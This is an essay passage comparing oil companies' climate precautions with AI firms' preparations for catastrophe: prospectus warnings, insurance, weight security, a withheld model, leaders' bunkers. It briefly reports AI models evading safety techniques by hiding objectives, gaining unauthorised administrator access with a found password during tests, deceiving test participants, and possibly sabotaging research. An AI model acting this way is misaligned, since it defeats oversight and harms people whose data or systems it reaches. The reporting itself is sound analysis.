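Shell, at least, knew that climate change would harm other people. Its 1988 report warned of effects on living standards and food supplies, according to the NZ Herald. *A Crack in the Shell* records that Shell's 1991 film *Climate of Concern* described groundwater turning salty, damage to farming and people driven from low-lying islands, whom the film called "greenhouse refugees". A company could acknowledge this and still argue openly that emission cuts would cost too much. Hormio writes that the verdict on the fictional company would be "another matter" if its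 advertisements had accepted the science and argued from economic costs. Imperial took roughly that position in 1990 and 1991, which gave Canadians a chance to weigh the company's costs against their own.

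## Whether AI companies' preparations can be read the same way

In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, imagined ExxonMobil publishing an admirable statement on climate change. The company calls prevention its core value, says it has listened at length to leading environmentalists, and promises to follow their advice, but only once climate change "starts to be a real threat". Alexander was writing about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had just set out its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work.

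Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, draws nearly the opposite comparison. He argues that most twentieth-century businesses facing unwelcome science sowed doubt about it. In December 1953, for example, American cigarette executives met in New York and decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. Duane Levine gave Exxon's board similar advice in 1989. AI companies, by contrast, talk constantly about possible future dangers, which Kayser-Bril regards as their way of holding off regulation today.

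Both writers judge what AI companies say. Neither argument relies on what the companies have bought or built to protect themselves, the kind of evidence that made the Troll and Sable platforms famous.

### Leaders who warn and keep building

Mobil's advertisements cast doubt on the science, whereas several AI leaders have told the public that their own products might be disastrous. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* points out that they did so voluntarily.

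Some AI company leaders have put numbers on the risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). In 2024 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, put the chance of AI going "bad" at 10–20%, according to *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a company-by-company record of such remarks. In June 2026 Anthropic urged a global pause in development, according to the headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026).

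Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $30 billion by April 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Critics therefore tend to accuse AI companies of ignoring their own warnings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit that has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) says that OpenAI often makes decisions that would be "dangerously misguided" by the company's own earlier standards. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10%.

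Preparations at Anthropic would therefore have to be read differently. A higher deck was awkward for Mobil because it was hard to reconcile with the company's advertisements. A costly precaution at Anthropic would be consistent with what Amodei tells the public, so it would be more awkward for the company if a precaution were found to be missing.

Some technology leaders do play down the danger. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, which appears to date from 2024, found that Musk was the only serving head of a Big Tech firm who had explicitly said that AI threatens human existence. The others generally dismissed the idea and argued that the benefits would far outweigh the risks. If one of those firms had paid for private protection against an AI disaster, its position would be much closer to Mobil's.

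Companies can also warn about distant dangers while resisting rules on their current products. In June 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3, an early model, was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. Its claim about GPT-3 is consistent with Altman's signing the extinction sentence, because GPT-3 was far weaker than the systems he was worried about. It also fits Kayser-Bril's argument that companies can easily talk of future catastrophe while lobbying about the present.

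Some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks of AI to help Anthropic's reputation and business, CBS News reported in November 2025. Amodei answered that his concerns were genuine and that "some of the things just can be verified now". People can check whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but not whether the chance of extinction is 10–25%, which is a reason to look at what the companies spend money on.

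### Five kinds of preparation

The last column of the table gives the threshold probability for each measure.

| Preparation | Cost | Whom it protects | Who required it | Threshold implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk warnings in a share prospectus | Legal fees, and possibly a lower share price | The company and its investors | US securities law | Close to zero |
| Insurance and money for claims | Premiums, or cash the company can't use elsewhere | The company, its directors and people with claims | Partly courts, otherwise the company's choice | Unknown without the premiums |
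| Security for model weights | Staff, equipment and slower research | The company first, then the public | Mainly the company itself | Low, since theft also hurts business |
| Safety frameworks and withheld models | Lost sales and delay | The company and the public | Mainly the company, though some law now applies | 2% to 50% in the example below |
| Leaders' own supplies or shelters | Little for a rich person | The leader, and perhaps colleagues | Nobody | Very low |

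### Warnings in a prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first describe what could go wrong. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern.

The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor guide to how worried it is, though reporters made much of the length of Anthropic's. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28%. The rocket company SpaceX, which had also filed to sell shares, used 38 pages out of more than 250, or about 15%. But according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800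 words, while that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that few people see as a threat to civilisation, ran to 50,400. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had used only 15,600.

Lawyers have good reason to list every possible risk, because investors can sue a company that hid a serious risk but have little to complain about if it warned them of one that never materialized. A warning about extinction takes only a few lines, so a company might include one even if it put the probability at one in a thousand or less.

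The State of AI, a little-known news site, argues that the prospectus still marks a change. Anthropic had benefited for years from discussing existential risk, because it made the company look more responsible than its rivals. Risk factors, by contrast, are formal statements to prospective investors, and the company can be liable for them. That is a fair point about honesty, but liability does not show whether management thinks the risk is 1% or 20%.

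The factual disclosures are more useful than the warnings about humanity. Anthropic wrote that its models produce "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including research on safety. It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result", as Nolan reported. Mills noted that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real external systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator control and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

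These are claims about events and current practice, so a false one could bring trouble with regulators. They show that Anthropic's managers knew about specific failures in October 2026. The only surviving evidence this specific from the oil companies' design work is the half metre at Sable.

Exxon Mobil first told shareholders in 2007 that climate change could hurt its profits, about eleven years after Mobil's engineers included that half metre in a specification. Anthropic issued its warning before the public could buy its shares. That counts in its favour, although the law required it to say something about risk and its leaders had already said much of the same in interviews.

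Two writers have also criticized the warnings, on different grounds. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote at great length about dangers to shareholders but little about dangers to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Much of the imbalance comes from securities law, which exists to protect people who buy shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety so that it would sound like a normal business. In the same filing, Anthropic's founders told investors that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good".

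If Mowshowitz is right, the filing understates what the founders believe, though the usual suspicion is that they exaggerate. Both could be true, because a founder may sound more worried in a public essay than in a document meant to sell stock.

### Insurance and money for claims

Insurance resembles the oil companies' design allowances more closely because it costs money and protects the buyer. In October 2025, Reuters summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks (Dey, 2025). Another source told the Financial Times that the figure was much lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in the lawsuits against it.

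OpenAI had also considered insuring itself. One option was a captive, an insurer that a firm sets up to cover its own risks. The money would come from roughly $60 billion of investors' funds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

In September 2025 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had sued it over copyright. The settlement is five times the top figure for OpenAI's insurance cover. Dey reported that Anthropic was paying partly from its own funds. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the company later disclosed in its prospectus that insurance had not fully covered the settlement.

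If the price of an insurance policy were public, readers could work out how likely a claim would have to be for the policy to be worth buying. For example, if $300 million of cover cost $15 million a year, it would be worth buying for a company that put the yearly chance of a full claim above 5%. A more risk-averse company might buy it at a lower chance. Nobody has published the real premium, and the policy may have exclusions that matter more than its limit.

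Money in a captive insurer means something different, because it doesn't reduce the loss and only ensures that cash is available to pay for it. A company that sets aside money for copyright suits is also responding to cases that authors have already filed, and even an executive who is sure of winning would want a reserve. So these plans show that OpenAI took its lawsuits seriously in 2025, but they are almost no evidence of what it expected from more powerful AI.

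The prospectus deals with larger losses. In it, Anthropic warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" and that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the worst case (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). This warning is about the size of the loss, and a company could write it while believing that the event was extremely unlikely.

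Insurers lack reliable records of past losses to price such risks, as EconoFact explains. They also depend on losses happening separately, so that premiums from customers without losses can pay the claims of the others. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a future AI system that its developer could run as millions of copies at once. If every copy had the same flaw, the claims could arrive together. A company may therefore be uninsured because nobody would sell it a policy, so an outsider can't assume that it chose to go without.

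Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a fixed limit. Unlike buying insurance, signing them adds to the company's risk. A company that expected very large claims would be reluctant to sign, so the indemnities suggest that Anthropic considered such claims unlikely or the contracts very profitable. But indemnities usually apply to particular kinds of claim, and a promise to cover a customer's copyright dispute would be little evidence of how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is.

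### Guarding the model weights

Training an AI model produces a huge file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic announced stronger protection for its weights in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025). The measures included more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data could leave the secure computers.

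Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, was dangerous enough to need this level of protection under its own rules. It applied the protection because it could no longer rule out the danger. The engineers at Sable similarly prepared for a possibility without predicting it when they wrote that a half-metre rise "may be assumed".

The announcement gives a dated decision and a reason, which outsiders rarely get. But the model weights are also among an AI company's most valuable assets. A rival that stole them would get a product that was very expensive to develop, so even a company with no fear of bioweapons would protect them. To learn about Anthropic's view of catastrophe, an investigator would have to identify the controls that go beyond what ordinary commercial secrecy would justify, and find out how much they cost.

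### Frameworks, rivals and internal use

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, set out what the company would do as its models became more dangerous. It defined a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. Anthropic still calls the policy a "voluntary framework" in the third version, but California has required the largest developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. The early frameworks are therefore better evidence of what a company would do without being required to.

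The third version also weakened Anthropic's earlier commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem", because the total danger depends on several developers. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

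Imperial Oil made the same argument in 1991, when it said Canada should not cut emissions without its trading partners. The threshold formula gives this argument some support. If a company pauses alone and its rivals build the dangerous system a few months later, the pause prevents only a small part of the expected loss, and the threshold may rise above any probability the company believes. So dropping the promise does not show that Anthropic had stopped worrying. But a company that had never intended to accept losses for the sake of restraint could give the same explanation, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two apart.

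A company's use of its own models is more revealing. Anthropic has published assessments of the risk that its models will cause harm without prompting from a malicious user. In February 2026 it judged that risk low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In some tests the model was more willing than its predecessors to manipulate or deceive other participants. Eight months later Anthropic warned investors that badly behaved models could undermine its research or introduce weaknesses into future models, but it kept using its models for much of its code and research.

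Here the formula gives an upper limit on the chance of sabotage a company would accept. Suppose the models' help is worth $5 billion a year to the company and serious sabotage would cost it $50 billion. Using them makes sense only if the yearly chance of sabotage is below 10%. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any company that relies on a tool it calls risky. Its managers probably believe the current danger to the company itself is small enough to accept.

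Competition can raise this limit. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. If managers believe this, the automation is worth far more to them than the wages it saves, and they might accept a much higher risk.

### One withheld model, with numbers

In April 2026, Anthropic had no plans to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the general public. Axios reported that the model could find and exploit critical weaknesses in the operating systems and web browsers that most people use. Withholding a finished product is the AI industry's closest equivalent to an oil company paying for a taller platform, because the company gives up money to avoid a particular harm.

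The example below treats the harm as a large cyberattack by people using the model. It makes three assumptions:

- Withholding the model for a year costs Anthropic $1.5 billion in profit. That is 5% of its annualised revenue that April.
- An attack would cost the company $30 billion in legal claims, lost customers and new restrictions.
- Withholding the model prevents half of that loss on average. Attackers might find other tools or steal the model.

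The threshold is 1.5 ÷ (0.5 × 30), or 10%. If these figures were right and Anthropic acted only to protect itself, its managers must have thought a general release carried at least a 10% chance of such an attack. The threshold changes a great deal when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| An attack would cost the company $131 billion | 2.3% |
| Withholding prevents only a tenth of the loss | 50% |
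| Withholding brings $1 billion of other benefits | 3.3% |
| Withholding costs only $300 million | 2% |

The $131 billion is the cash Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand in October. The row on other benefits includes reputation, since a company that sells to businesses by stressing safety may win customers by withholding a dangerous model. Goodwill from governments could also have value. If such benefits came to $1.5 billion, they would cover the cost of withholding the model even if nobody feared an attack.

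The last row matters because computing power was scarce. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had underestimated how much it would need, Mills reported. A company without enough chips for its existing customers gives up little by keeping another model off the market. Nothing published shows that this was why Anthropic held the model back, but anyone who used only the company's revenue to estimate what that decision cost could greatly overstate the figure.

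Anthropic's later account of its policy fits the idea that restraint is costly. The company told investors that it might delay, restrict or withhold a model that needed more testing, and that doing so could harm its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It did not estimate the harm in dollars.

By the same numbers, self-protection is a poor substitute for protecting the public. Suppose the attack would cause $500 billion of damage, within the range that Anthropic first used to define a catastrophe. Counting everyone's losses, withholding the model would be worth the $1.5 billion cost if the chance of an attack were above 0.6%. But the company could not pay out much more than it owned, so even if it stood to lose $131 billion, withholding would be in its own interest only above 2.3%. Shareholders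 would also lose the value of their stock, which lowers the company's threshold somewhat. At a chance of 1%, a purely selfish company would release the model even though the public would want it withheld.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Independent trustees can choose most of the board. If its managers take those duties seriously, they may have withheld the model even though they thought the probability of an attack was well below any figure in the table. That makes the decision better evidence that they were concerned for other people and weaker evidence that they thought an attack was likely.

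### Bunkers and gas masks

Journalists have shown great interest in how AI leaders personally prepare for disaster. In 2016, Sam Altman told Tad Friend of the New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in California that he could fly to. Altman was already involved with OpenAI, which had started the year before, but his fears included an engineered virus and nuclear war as well as an attack by AI.

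A stockpile of this kind costs a wealthy investor very little. If it would save his life in even a few of the disasters he had in mind, he could reasonably buy it even if the chance of such a disaster were one in many thousands. Much of it would also be useful after an earthquake, a sensible thing to prepare for in California. The stockpile is therefore weak evidence about AI, and since OpenAI did not buy it, it is not evidence about the company.

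In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao reports that in 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told a group of researchers that the company would definitely build a bunker before releasing AGI. He said going inside would be optional. Sutskever expected governments to want the technology so badly that the scientists who built it would need protection.

Sutskever's remark about a bunker described a struggle between people over a powerful machine, though it is often repeated as proof that OpenAI's scientists expected AI to kill everyone. A bunker might help against kidnappers or a missile. The remark does suggest that he took seriously the possibility that OpenAI would soon build AGI. But nobody has reported that OpenAI paid for a bunker, so the remark is only a statement about a future precaution, and such statements are easy to make.

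### Why nobody can hedge against extinction

A company can limit its loss from a stolen model or a lawsuit, but not from a disaster that kills its customers, staff and shareholders. Insurance and financial reserves would be useless because no one would be left to receive a payment and there would be nothing to buy. In the threshold formula, the fraction of the loss that the measure prevents is then zero, so no probability is high enough to justify the expense.

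So an AI company's lack of a plan for surviving human extinction is no evidence of whether its leaders expect it. An executive who thought extinction had a 25% chance and one who thought it impossible would both decline to buy insurance against it, because money would be worthless if it happened, as in Baccelli's example of the election expert.

The two industries differ greatly in this respect. Climate change could damage a platform and leave its owner in business, so the height of a deck could be evidence of what engineers feared. AI companies also face harms they could survive, and their conduct is evidence mainly about those: theft of weights, claims for damages, and misuse by criminals. If a company says it fears theft but lets hundreds of employees copy its weights, that is good evidence that it does not fear theft very much.

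Leaders who fear extinction can still try to make it less likely, most obviously by stopping building. Continuing to build can be consistent with sincere warnings, depending on what a leader thinks would happen if the company stopped, though many critics treat it as proof of insincerity. Suppose a chief executive puts the chance of extinction at 20% if the company carries on and 19% if it closes, because its rivals would continue. The company's existence then adds one percentage point to the risk. Someone who expected their company to make the industry safer might put the chance at 21% if it closed. Both people could believe their warnings of a 20% risk and still keep their companies running.

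The second belief makes it a duty to continue, so a founder has a strong reason to want it to be true. The first should trouble anyone who holds it, because one percentage point of extinction risk, across eight billion people, is an average of 80 million deaths. A leader who accepts that risk for profit is sincere about the danger but careless about other people, which is a different fault from pretending to believe in the danger.

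Employees' actions are easier to interpret than their employers'. A researcher who resigns gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares, so the resignation in September 2026 is stronger evidence of that researcher's belief than a signature on an open letter. But it shows the belief of only one employee, who had no authority over the company's plans. Colleagues who shared that fear may have stayed because they thought they could do more good inside the company.

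### Records that would come closer to a platform specification

Unlike Mobil's specification for Sable, AI companies' public documents seldom give an amount, a period and a cause together. Risk factors describe a danger but give no amount, and safety policies describe what a company will do but not what it will cost.

A budget would be useful evidence if it tied spending to a specific feared event. For example, a company might reserve 5% of its chips for monitoring its own models and record which failure the monitoring should catch. Those chips could not serve customers, so the lost capacity would be easy to measure. The size of the reserve would be more informative than its existence, as with the first and second half metre of deck height.

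Board papers on a delayed release would be better still. They might contain an estimate of the lost sales, the probability managers assigned to misuse, and the arguments of those who wanted to go ahead. With such papers for Claude Mythos Preview, the example above would not need invented figures. A record of the board rejecting a cheap precaution could be just as useful, because it would put an upper limit on how serious the directors thought the risk was.

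Insurance applications are a less obvious but promising source of evidence. A company that wants a lower premium has a reason to describe its risks as small, so an alarming estimate in its application would go against its interest. The company also must not mislead the insurer, which may otherwise refuse to pay a claim.

The date and the audience matter for all of these. A safety budget set before any law required it is stronger evidence than the same budget set afterwards, just as the Mackenzie calculations were weaker evidence because Canada had demanded them. An internal paper can also have an innocent explanation that isn't clear from its wording, as the judge in New York found with Exxon Mobil's two carbon prices.

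Some AI companies' internal papers may become public sooner than the oil companies' did. Anthropic disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, according to Sellers. Copyright owners are also suing several developers. But investigators will ask for papers relevant to their own case, and a dispute over copied books gives them little reason to request a memo about why a company did not release a model.
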